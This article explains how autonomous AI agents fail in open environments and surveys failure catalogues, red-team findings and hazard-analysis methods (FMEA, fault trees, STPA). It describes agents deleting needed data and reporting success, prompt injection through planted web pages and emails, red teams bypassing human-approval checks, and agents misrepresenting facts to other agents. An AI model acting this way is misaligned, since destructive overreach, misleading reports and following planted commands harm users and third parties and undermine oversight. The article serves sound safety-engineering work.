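# How autonomous AI systems can fail in open environments: listing the failure modes and limiting the harm

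## What is a failure mode, and what makes an environment open?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps on its own towards a goal. Companies now leave agents running for hours or days on the internet, where they meet people, programs and other agents that nobody picked beforehand. The agent incidents of 2026 made it practically important to know how many distinct ways such a system can fail, and whether anyone can list them before switching it on. Engineers have long asked the same questions about pumps and valves, and more recently about self-driving cars, and most of the vocabulary for describing failures comes from them.

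In an invented example, a dental practice's server is almost full, and the receptionist tells an agent to free disk space. The agent lists the largest folders and finds a 400-gigabyte one named "old_2025" that nobody has opened for eight months. It deletes the folder and reports success. The folder held the only backup of the patients' records. Three weeks later the main disk fails and the records are lost.

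### An agent and its harness

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. On its own it keeps no memory between calls and runs no loop, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop and provides tools, memory, instructions and limits. When the model at the dental practice produced text amounting to "delete this folder", the harness turned the text into a command, ran it, and passed the result back so that the model could produce the next step. Hugging Face summarizes this as agent = model + harness, but warns that developers have not agreed on the terms. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" only for the loop that runs them.

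The same model could not have destroyed anything in a harness with no delete command. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. It also separates what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves its surroundings in. An agent may say it has booked a flight, for example, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. At the dental practice, the agent's closing message correctly said that the space was free but gave no hint of the loss.

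### Cause, failure mode, incident and impact

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system comes to act against its operator's intent or cause harm. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "manner in which failure occurs", and one of its examples is a valve that does not open. Electropedia's entry *failure cause* (2024) defines a cause as the "set of circumstances that leads to failure". Reliability engineers distinguish the two. Vatn's lecture notes, *TPK4120* (2021), define a mode as independent of its cause. If corrosion causes a leak, for example, the leak is the mode, and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, says it is wrong to list corrosion as a failure mode.

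At the dental practice, the failure mode is that the agent deletes data its operator needs. The main cause is an instruction that didn't specify what to keep. An incident is one occurrence of a failure, in this case the deletion on a particular afternoon. The impact is the resulting harm, which was the loss of the patients' records.

Mixing these levels makes a count unreliable. Suppose two more businesses give agents the same job. At an architect's office, the agent looks up advice online, opens a page containing a planted command to delete the oldest archive, and deletes the archive. At a web shop, the agent compresses the live database to save space, and the shop cannot take orders for a day.

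| Business | Cause | Failure mode | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental practice | Instruction omits what to keep | Agent deletes data the operator needs | Patients' records lost |
| Architect's office | Planted command on a web page | Agent deletes data the operator needs | None so far; the originals survive |
| Web shop | Instruction omits what to keep | Agent makes live data unavailable | A day's orders lost |

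The table lists three incidents, two causes, two failure modes and two kinds of impact. An analyst who labels every cause, mode and impact a "failure mode" counts six, although the agents did only two things wrong, and the count will rise with each new cause or impact. Anyone comparing published catalogues of agent failures encounters this problem.

*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) proposes a similar separation for financial firms' risk registers. An incident may have several causes, and the register records every material impact, but each incident gets exactly one primary event so that nobody counts it twice. Under this scheme, prompt injection (text planted to redirect a model) is a cause, and the unauthorised payment or deletion it leads to is the risk. But one of Politano's rules still classifies events by cause. An event is "unauthorized execution" if hostile input redirected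 the agent, and "autonomous policy violation" if the agent overstepped with no outside push. The dentist's deletion and the architect's would probably go in different categories, although the agents did the same thing. A bank may well want that, because different people would fix the two problems, but the list of categories is then no longer a list of ways of failing.

*Name it to tame it* sets out the OECD's competing definition of "incident", which requires actual harm, for instance to health, infrastructure, rights or property. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Under these definitions, the architect's office has arguably had only a hazard, as had the dental practice until its main disk broke. A database limited to harmful events will miss failures that have not yet done damage.

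Even a strict analyst has to choose a level of detail. In Vatn's example, a pump stops because a bearing failed, the bearing failed because it lacked grease, and it lacked grease because maintenance procedures were poor. The chain continues through at least five rounds of "why?". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the general rule for computers that a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. So "the model treats an unopened folder as rubbish" is a failure mode of the model and a cause of the agent's failure. A list that includes both this and "the agent deletes needed data" counts one problem twice. According to *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, existing taxonomies of software failure do not keep consistently to one level, whether the whole system, its functions or its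 code.

A harder problem is that a failure mode is a way of not meeting a requirement, so a full list of modes needs a full list of requirements. Rausand's pump must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute, so its modes are easy to list: no output, too little, too much, or too much fluctuation. A mobile phone's functions are much harder to list, and Rausand invites his students to try. The dentist's agent performed its one stated function, freeing space, but nobody had written down the requirement to keep whatever the practice could not replace. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this case, in which a system complies with its specification but still fails its users, who may recognise the failure only from its consequences.

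They did build a closed grid for faults, their term for causes. Eight two-way distinctions, such as malicious or not and internal or external, give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. They judged 31 of these likely and said more might turn up. Such a grid can have a cell for every fault without identifying any particular fault. For example, it has a cell for "incomplete instruction" but doesn't record that old_2025 is the only copy.

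### Open environments

An open environment, such as the internet, is one where the operator does not control the contents or the other actors and cannot list them. The agent receives inputs that nobody chose in advance, such as the planted page at the architect's office. Other actors also respond to what the agent does, so whoever planted that page can plant more after seeing the trick work. Finally, the effects reach third parties, such as the dentist's patients, whose records were lost although they never dealt with the agent.

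Unchosen input is especially troublesome for agents built on language models, because they receive both their instructions and the material they read as text. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* lists as one of the harness's risks that untrusted content can enter the agent's working context and be mistaken for an instruction.

A warehouse robot works in nearly the opposite setting. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes Kiva, a system of robot vehicles that share a building. The operator can choose the floor, the shelves, the other robots and the people who may enter, and if a robot drops a load, the damage mostly stays indoors. *The Proving Grounds*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, credits this "more controlled environment" for commercial autonomous robots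 taking hold in warehouses rather than on roads. Openness comes in degrees. An agent on a single server with no network connection is nearer to the warehouse, though even there the operator may have forgotten what is on the disk.

### The conditions a system is built for

Carmakers cannot close the public road, so they restrict when and where the car drives itself. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers built it for. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road and traffic. An entry in another glossary, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect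 when the conditions no longer hold, and then hand control to a driver or reach a state of minimal risk by itself.

Regulators have taken up the idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. An earlier draft required manufacturers to describe the domain in detail, including speed limits, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

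The idea of a domain applies only partly to agents. Anyone can write down a domain such as "this server, these four folders, no network", and a harness can enforce it. "Any task on the web" is closer to level 5, the highest grade of driving automation. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an ISO standard, treats the level 5 domain as unlimited. It is also harder for an agent than for a car to detect the edge of its domain. A car's camera can register fog, but a folder's name, size and date don't show that it is the last copy.

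### Known and unknown scenarios

Surprises still occur inside any domain, and carmakers have a separate standard for them, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers dangers that arise although no part of the car has broken. The 2021 draft gives as examples a system that perceives its surroundings wrongly and a decision algorithm that behaves unexpectedly. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the standard divides the underlying weaknesses into specifications that contribute to the danger, perhaps by being incomplete, and shortfalls in the system's technical ability. These weaknesses cause harm only in particular scenarios, when what the standard calls a triggering condition occurs. The dentist's loss fits this scheme well, because the delete command worked, the instruction was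 incomplete, and the triggering condition was a lone backup with an uninformative name.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by crossing known and unknown with safe and unsafe, as Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a software vendor's introduction, sets out. Applied to the disk-cleaning agent, they look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: clearing the temporary files, which the developers have tested | Area 2: clearing a disk that has a folder named "backup", which the developers have foreseen |
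| **Unknown** | Area 4: clearing a disk with Finnish folder names, which nobody has tried and which would go well | Area 3: clearing a disk whose only backup is in old_2025 |

Much of the engineering work is moving scenarios out of Area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how a program can do some of this. The program writes a layout for a simulated robot, runs it, and flags an Area 3 discovery if a safety measure drops below zero at any moment of the run. The flagged scenario is now known, so it belongs in Area 2. Engineers can therefore see scenarios leave Area 3 but not how many remain. According to the summary in *Automotive Industry Insights*, published by the automotive standards body ASAM, they must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones, but the standard does not require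 them to empty Area 3.

That likelihood is harder to estimate for an agent on the internet, because an attacker can study the agent, target its weak spot and make a rare scenario common. Fog, by contrast, forms regardless of where a car's camera is weakest. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse from this standard, so it would not cover the planted web page in the architect example.

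### Listing failures or limiting harm

One of the two broad ways to deal with Area 3 is listing failures, which means finding failure modes and guarding against each. This usually produces scenario-specific safeguards, which are rules, filters or training examples that each target one described kind of failure. An example is the rule "never delete a folder with 'backup' in its name", which would not have prevented the deletion of old_2025.

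Limiting harm means capping how much damage any failure can do, or how often it can happen, without knowing what form it will take. It relies on general limits, which restrict access, spending, speed or reach whatever the cause of the failure. For example, the harness might move everything the agent deletes into a store that the agent cannot empty for thirty days. Or it might let the agent clean only one server a week, so that a person has time to check for a failure before it happens again. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes deleting data as irreversible, along with payments and sent messages. The store makes deletion reversible for thirty days, and it would have worked equally well for the dentist's vague instruction and the architect's planted command.

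General limits also depend on assumptions. Avižienis and colleagues write about fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working despite faults, and note that the faults a design can tolerate depend on which ones its developers assumed. A store that keeps deleted data for thirty days helps only if somebody misses the data within that time. The dental practice needed its backup after three weeks, so a fourteen-day store would have been useless. The store does nothing for the web shop, whose agent deleted no data. If the store is on the same disk, deleting data frees no space for a month, so an agent asked to free space has not done its job.

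## How many ways of failing have been catalogued?

Published lists of the ways AI systems fail range from ten entries or fewer to 1,725. Their compilers looked at different evidence, chose different levels of detail, and often mixed causes with failure modes and impacts, so the length of a list is a poor guide to how much trouble its compiler saw. Such mixing could turn three disk-cleaning incidents into six "failure modes".

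### Lists from red teams and expert panels

In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents. Its AI Red Team, which deliberately tries to make the company's systems fail, first catalogued the failures it had produced in Microsoft's own agents. The team then asked colleagues across the company to vet the list and interviewed outside developers to refine it.

Microsoft's taxonomy separates security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also classes failures as novel if they occur only in agents, such as a breakdown in the messages between two agents, or existing if other AI systems share them, such as bias. Microsoft described the effects of failures separately, so lost data doesn't have to be listed as another failure mode. The announcement didn't say how many modes the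 taxonomy contains, but Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, puts the total at more than 30.

Much of that first version was forecast. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which appeared in June 2026, draws on a further twelve months of red teaming against deployed agents and adds seven categories. Three of them follow changes in the technology:

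- attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, since agents now operate ordinary graphical interfaces
- tampering with the plugins and tool descriptions that agents load from third parties
- abuse of the Model Context Protocol, which had become the standard way to connect models to tools

Goal hijacking, by contrast, was split off from an existing category. The 2025 list already had "agent compromise", and Microsoft gave a separate entry to redirecting an agent's goal without taking the agent over. So not all seven additions are wholly new ways to fail. The remaining ones are an agent gaining privileges by making false claims to another agent, material planted early in a session that skews later steps, and an agent revealing its own tools and instructions.

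According to Microsoft, the year of testing confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. The announcement doesn't list the falsified predictions or any categories removed because of them, so it is hard to judge how accurate the forecast was. Microsoft reports that the safeguard testers defeated most consistently was the requirement for a person to approve an action, and that instructions hidden in outside content remained their most reliable way to get into a system. Several of their attacks required no human action after someone had started the agent.

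The best-known short list comes from OWASP (2025), a community of security specialists, which chose to limit it to ten entries. OWASP drew on more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from bodies such as the European Commission. The list covers what OWASP calls the "most critical" security risks, including hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused privileges. The architect's planted web page clearly belongs on such a list. The dentist's vague instruction is at best a marginal case, because it involved no attacker.

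### Lists from recorded runs

Other researchers started from logs of what agents had done. The most widely used result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers teams of agents working on one task and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: problems with the system's design, such as losing the conversation history; problems between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification; and problems with checking the work, such as stopping too early or wrongly declaring success. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) puts the evidence behind MAST at over 1,600 recorded runs from seven software frameworks.

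Three annotators independently labelled 15 runs to test whether different people would apply the labels consistently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, on a scale where 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance and 1 means they always agreed. This is high agreement, though 15 runs is a small sample.

Cemri and colleagues did not claim to cover every failure. They count a run as a failure when the system does not achieve its intended task, which leaves out important cases where the system achieves the task but causes harm. The dentist's agent did free the disk space, so an annotator could reasonably have marked that run a success.

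In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) used MAST, other lists and their own failed runs to make a coarser list of ten failure modes: four in reasoning, three in controlling the sequence of steps, and three in action.

MAST also assumes that the agents are on the same side. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* They gave each agent its own private documents and its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Some pairs of agents shared a goal, while others, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's, had opposing goals. The researchers identified 20 failure modes in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios. In one run, an agent preparing an antitrust document listed an expert's report as "not provided". Another agent had the report, but nobody had asked that agent for it. The researchers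 found no agent in any run that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

This is some of the best evidence that openness adds new failure modes as well as making old ones more frequent. Misrepresentation and leaks to the other side rarely arise in a team that works for one employer, but on the internet an agent may at any time meet a counterpart that works for someone else.

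### Lists from bug reports

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 agent software projects on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and studied a sample of 385 faults by hand. They found 34 types of fault. They also listed 12 kinds of symptom separately from 12 root causes, which few other lists do.

Their entries are mostly defects in the harness and the software beneath it. Problems with installing or updating other software account for 72 faults, and errors in documentation for eight. Only 24 faults showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role. Shah and colleagues note that such behaviour is harder to diagnose because it often occurs without a crash. The lack of a crash probably also makes people less likely to report it.

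In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) used two kinds of evidence, 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, so they could measure how much the evidence shapes the list. They derived a first set of failure types from the papers and tried it on the GitHub episodes, adding a type only when several episodes shared a mechanism that no existing type covered. The final list has 65 types in 16 families, grouped by whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible.

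The mix of failures differed sharply between the two kinds of evidence. Failures of an outside tool or service made up 26% of the GitHub episodes but under 3% of the records from papers. Planning failures made up 8% of the records from papers but under 1% of the GitHub episodes. Li and colleagues warn that neither set shows how often each failure happens in practice. Some failures are easier to notice than others. A broken connection produces an error message that a developer can paste into a report, whereas the dentist's agent reported success.

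### A list of lists

The largest count is in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which describes a database of 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing frameworks. The project's public page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database covers all of AI, including job losses and the environmental harm from data centres. One subdomain covers risks from interacting agents.

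The database grows as people publish more frameworks. It opened in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 frameworks and passed 1,700 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Each entry links to the passage it came from, so a risk described in six frameworks can take up six entries. Slattery and colleagues point out that authors use different words for the same problem and the same word for different problems, which makes such duplicates hard to merge.

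| List | Evidence | What it counts | Broadest groups | Finest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Failed runs and earlier lists | Failures within an agent's run | 3 | 10 |
| OWASP | Over 100 contributors | The most critical security risks | None | 10 |
| MAST | Over 1,600 runs | Failures of agent teams to complete a task | 3 | 14 |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Over 2,500 runs | Failures between agents with separate principals | 4 | 20 |
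| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults from GitHub | Defects in agent software | 4 | 34 |
| Microsoft | Red teaming and interviews | Safety and security failures of agents | 2 | Over 30 by Liu's count, plus 7 in 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | 397 records from papers, 1,196 episodes from GitHub | Mechanisms of failure, inside and outside the agent | 3 | 65 |
| Slattery and colleagues | 74 frameworks | Risks from AI of every kind | 7 | 1,725 |

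### Why the totals differ

Much of the variation in these counts comes from the level of detail. Li and colleagues sorted a single set of 1,593 records into 3, 16 or 65 kinds, depending on the level of their classification tree. OWASP's list has no groups, but each of the others in the table has between two and seven groups at its broadest level, and their counts diverge only at finer levels.

The failures themselves don't determine how finely a list should divide them. The dentist's deletion would probably go under "insufficient context" in the list by Bi and colleagues, under failing to ask for clarification in MAST, and under "lack of capability or robustness" in the MIT database. A more detailed list could have separate categories for deleting files, database tables and emails, and then divide files into backups and originals.

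Many catalogues also list causes as kinds of failure. Li and colleagues deliberately separated failures that looked alike if they differed in cause, warning signs or remedy. When a call to an outside tool fails, for example, the agent may have invented a wrong argument, the service may have been down, or the service may have sent a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. These cases get different labels, but under the definitions used for pumps and valves they are one failure mode with three causes.

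Labelling failures by cause may help send a problem to the right engineer, though the evidence comes from a tiny sample. Li and colleagues examined 50 episodes from the largest cluster in their data and found a visible fix for 17. Among these, developers had fixed all ten externally caused failures outside the agent and four of the seven agent-caused failures inside it.

Listing attacks alongside accidents also inflates the total. All seven of Microsoft's additions describe attacks or things that help an attacker. Attack categories usually describe the attacker's method, so a list with separate entries for planted commands and vague instructions counts one failure mode twice when both lead an agent to delete needed data. Sometimes nobody can tell which entry applies. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that an outside observer cannot distinguish an honest but false "not provided" from a deliberate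 lie without checking the logs of what the agent could access.

### Combinations

A failed run seldom involves only one failure mode. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in computer systems. The failed runs averaged 2.6 distinct modes with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. A small mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action early in a run could lead to a series of further errors.

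If each combination counted as its own way of failing, the total would soon be unmanageable. Suppose an analyst has identified 30 conditions that can contribute to a failure, such as a vague instruction, a delete command with no undo, or a planted web page. To count the pairs, take 30 choices for one condition and 29 for the other, and halve the product because the order makes no difference:

30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs

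Three conditions can come in six different orders, so for triples the product is divided by six:

30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 triples

Testing each triple of the 30 conditions for one hour would take 169 days of continuous running. With 40 conditions, there would be 9,880 triples, more than twice as many. Some failures require four conditions. The dental practice lost its records because the instruction was vague, the folder's name did not identify it as a backup, no other copy existed, and the main disk failed three weeks later. Thirty conditions give 27,405 sets of four.

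But these figures overstate the number of ways to fail. Many conditions cannot occur together, many combinations do no harm, and many of the harmful ones end in the same failure mode. The dentist's four conditions, for example, produced one deletion and one loss. Real failures also cluster. Shah and colleagues' 34 fault types, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes allow 34 × 12 × 12 = 4,896 possible chains, and their 385 faults could cover less than 8% of these even if each followed a different chain. Yet 26 of the 28 errors in installing software had the same root cause, a change in another program that the agent software relied on. An engineer who dealt with that cause would not need to list the chains that include it.

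Only combinations whose parts are harmless alone remain worrying. Microsoft's testers found sequences of actions in which no single step clearly needed human review, but the overall result did. Checking 30 conditions one at a time would miss such a sequence.

### What a count can mean

The number of ways an agent can fail therefore depends on the level of detail chosen and on whether causes, attacks and combinations count. A figure of 14 or 65 describes a classification rather than measuring agents. A longer list does not necessarily cover more, either. Li and colleagues matched each of MAST's 14 modes to at least one of their 65 types, but MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

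Whether new failures fit a list's existing categories matters more than how many failures it contains. Li and colleagues tested this by freezing their taxonomy and repeating their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026. They found 12 further studies containing 69 failure records, 68 of which fitted an existing type. The remaining record, which concerned "context collapse", would need a new type but no new family.

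That result is encouraging, with reservations. The new records came from research papers, whose authors tend to describe failures in terms their colleagues already use. The 65 types also include general labels for cases where the evidence supports nothing more specific, and 77 of the GitHub episodes carry one such label, so a record can fit a type even if nobody has understood the failure. Incidents that no researcher selected, such as those the evaluation organisation METR has listed, would be a harder test. Statisticians can also use the single misfit in 69 to help estimate what is still missing.

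Other checks found more gaps. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, 84% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. Some of the others said it had gaps in its coverage of coordination between agents, which is MAST's speciality. Li and colleagues found no counterpart in MAST for 63% of their GitHub episodes, largely because MAST was never meant to cover broken tools and services. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that even the most thorough framework in the first version of the risk database missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks.

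Microsoft added seven new categories to its list within fourteen months. The contrast with Li and colleagues' 68 out of 69 may be due to what each list covers. Research papers describe much the same planning and tool errors from year to year, while a red team tries whatever the latest technology makes possible. If so, lists of attacks may keep growing after lists of accidents have stabilized, although two cases are too few to establish that.

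A vague list can also pass the test, because broad categories can absorb almost any new failure. Liu claims that more than 130 failure descriptions from other lists all map onto five types, which mostly shows how broad those types are. The evidence for them comes from one author at one company. The MIT database still had 24 subdomains after adding its last nine frameworks, which brought about 200 new entries.

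So a fit is meaningful only if different people would put the same incident in the same category. In early trials, Li and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa, a measure of agreement, of only 0.3 to 0.4. After they tightened the rules, agreement between a second person's labels and the originals ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the kind of label and the source. More categories did not always make sorting harder, since agreement on the records from papers was higher for the 65 failure types than for the five stages at which a failure could arise. Whether a record fits at all can also be a matter of opinion. When the researchers checked 50 episodes individually against MAST, their verdicts matched those from their general mapping in only 36.

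Software does worse. When Bi and colleagues simply asked models to diagnose a failed run, the best, GPT-5.1, was right 18% of the time. Their own tool, which first turns the log into a structured graph, was right 28% to 54% of the time on failures they had injected themselves. A company that relies on a model to sort its agents' failures may therefore file a new kind of failure under an old heading.

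The category must also be narrow enough to act on. Sebin and colleagues found "step repetition", one of MAST's failure modes, in over 90% of the runs that Kimi-K2 completed successfully, because an engineer investigating a fault often has good reason to check the same reading twice. A safeguard that stopped every repetition would have interrupted most of those runs. A much broader category, "lack of capability or robustness", correctly describes the dentist's lost backup, but nobody could write a rule from it that would have saved old_2025.

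## How do engineers search for failures before they happen?

Most catalogues list failures that people have already seen or predicted for agents in general. Before switching on a particular agent, an engineer needs to know how that agent could cause harm, and hazard analysis is a systematic procedure for finding out. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that over 100 such procedures exist in industry, but that analysts regularly use only a few.

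Suppose a small company sells booking software to hotels and publishes its code for anyone to read. Its agent reads the support mailbox. When a hotel reports a fault, the agent edits the code, runs the automated tests and asks an engineer to approve the change. If she approves, the agent releases the change to every hotel.

### Working forward from each part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the system's parts, writes down how each could fail, and works out the causes and effects. The analyst then rates each failure mode for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. With scales from 1 to 5, the highest possible number is 125. Part of the table for the hotel-software agent might look like this, with invented ratings:

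| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox connection | Cuts off long messages | Agent fixes the wrong fault | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Model | Follows a command planted in an email | A stranger decides what the code does | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Automated tests | Pass a faulty change | Hotels may receive the fault | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
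| Release tool | Releases an old version | Hotels lose a recent feature | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The company would start with the model, but FMEA also requires the analyst to examine routine parts, such as the mailbox connection, that a list of attacks on agents would leave out.

The ratings are judgements, and multiplying them can give odd results. A failure that could ruin the company, rated 5 for severity, 1 for frequency and 2 for detection, scores 10 and ranks below the cut-off messages. The table also doesn't show whether anyone can undo the effect. Partnership on AI treats stakes and reversibility as separate questions. For example, it counts altering critical code as high-stakes, but the company can withdraw a bad release, which it can't do with a sent email.

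Published catalogues of agent failures are hard to use in an FMEA table, because FMEA starts from a system's parts. Shah and colleagues criticise earlier catalogues for not connecting failures to components. An analyst who takes "step repetition" from the MAST catalogue still has to work out whether the failure comes from the model, the memory or the loop in the harness.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version for AI that links each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. It also covers problems in the organisation around the system, including unclear rules for escalating a problem and people's tendency to trust a machine's output (automation bias). For the hotel-software company, this would add a row for the engineer, who may approve changes without reading them.

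Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, applied severity ratings adapted from FMEA to an early-stage auditing system that was already running. They ran it 220 times on bundles of made-up audit documents, some of which contained planted errors of five kinds. Their monitors could not distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together hid the difference. One of these faults appeared in every run. Someone checking only for the five planted kinds of error would have missed these faults, which were the main problem.

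The ratings also reduced the work for people, who had to investigate 243 critical findings while software tracked 10,210 marginal ones. But the researchers knew beforehand that the system had integration defects, and a more mature system might give quite different results. Most of the researchers also work for Reins AI, a vendor.

### Working backward from a harm

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts one harm at the top and asks which events could produce it, alone or together, then repeats the question for each of those events until there is no need to go further. For the hotel-software agent, the harm could be that a harmful change reaches the hotels in a given month. That requires all three of these events, with invented probabilities:

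- The agent writes a harmful change, for either of two reasons:
  - a planted command arrives (0.20) and the agent follows it (0.10)
  - the agent makes a harmful mistake of its own (0.05)
- The tests miss the problem (0.30)
- The engineer approves the change (0.20)

Where events must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where either is enough, the analyst finds the chance that neither happens and subtracts it from 1:

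Planted command arrives and works: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

Agent writes a harmful change: 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.069

Harmful change reaches the hotels: 0.069 × 0.30 × 0.20 ≈ 0.004

That is about 0.4% a month, or once in 20 years. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the harm. There are two here, one starting with a planted command and one with an honest mistake. In both, the tests and the engineer fail to catch the problem, so improving either check helps against both.

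The multiplication assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the engineer approves whatever passes the tests, her 0.20 becomes 1, and the result rises to 0.069 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02, or once in four years. An attacker who can read the published tests could also write a command that produces a change the tests will miss. The tree covers only the harm at the top. A leak of a guest's personal details by the agent needs a separate tree, and somebody has to think of drawing it.

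*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes similar calculations for people who use AI in cyberattacks. It presents nine models, one for each type of attack. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups making 10 attempts each, with a 2% success rate and $50,000 of damage per success, would do $1 million of damage a year. If AI raised both the attempts and the success rate by half, to 15 and 3%, the damage would more than double, to $2.25 million.

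For one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI systems scored higher on tests of hacking skill. The researchers also had language models play experts. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges, to get a range for the total damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage.

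All four factors contributed, in proportions that varied by type of attack. A list entry such as "AI helps attackers" hides this variation. AI companies usually add safeguards once a model passes a threshold on a capability test, which hides it too. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models tended to estimate less added risk than the experts did, and with more confidence.

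### Asking how control could fail

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex systems with a lot of software begin with unsafe interactions between parts rather than with a broken part.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the dangerous system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. For the hotel-software company, one loss is that guests' details become public, and the hazard is that the published code contains personal data.

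The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and the information they get back. The engineer can instruct the agent, approve its changes and stop it. The agent can edit the code, release it and answer emails. Test results go back to the agent, and a summary of each change goes to the engineer.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks whether it could cause harm in any of four ways, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out as columns of a table. For the agent's command "release the change", the answers might be:

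| What the agent does | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|
| Does not give the command | Hotels go without an urgent security fix |
| Gives the command | The change contains a guest's personal details |
| Gives it too early, too late or out of order | New code goes live before the database is ready for it |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | Half the hotels run a version that the other half's data doesn't fit |

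Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would explain each answer. For example, a hotel might email a booking that crashed the software, and the agent could copy it, including the guest's details, into a new test to reproduce the crash. The fix works, the tests pass, the engineer approves a summary that doesn't mention the booking, and the company publishes the code as usual. Nothing has broken, and neither the FMEA table nor the fault tree above includes this case. A careful analyst could have added it to either, but STPA prompts the analyst to ask how a command could do harm even when it works.

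*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar leak, found by adapting STPA to a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. The researchers listed everyone the agent might affect, asked what each person would value, and turned each value into a possible loss. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and checking each tool separately would find nothing wrong.

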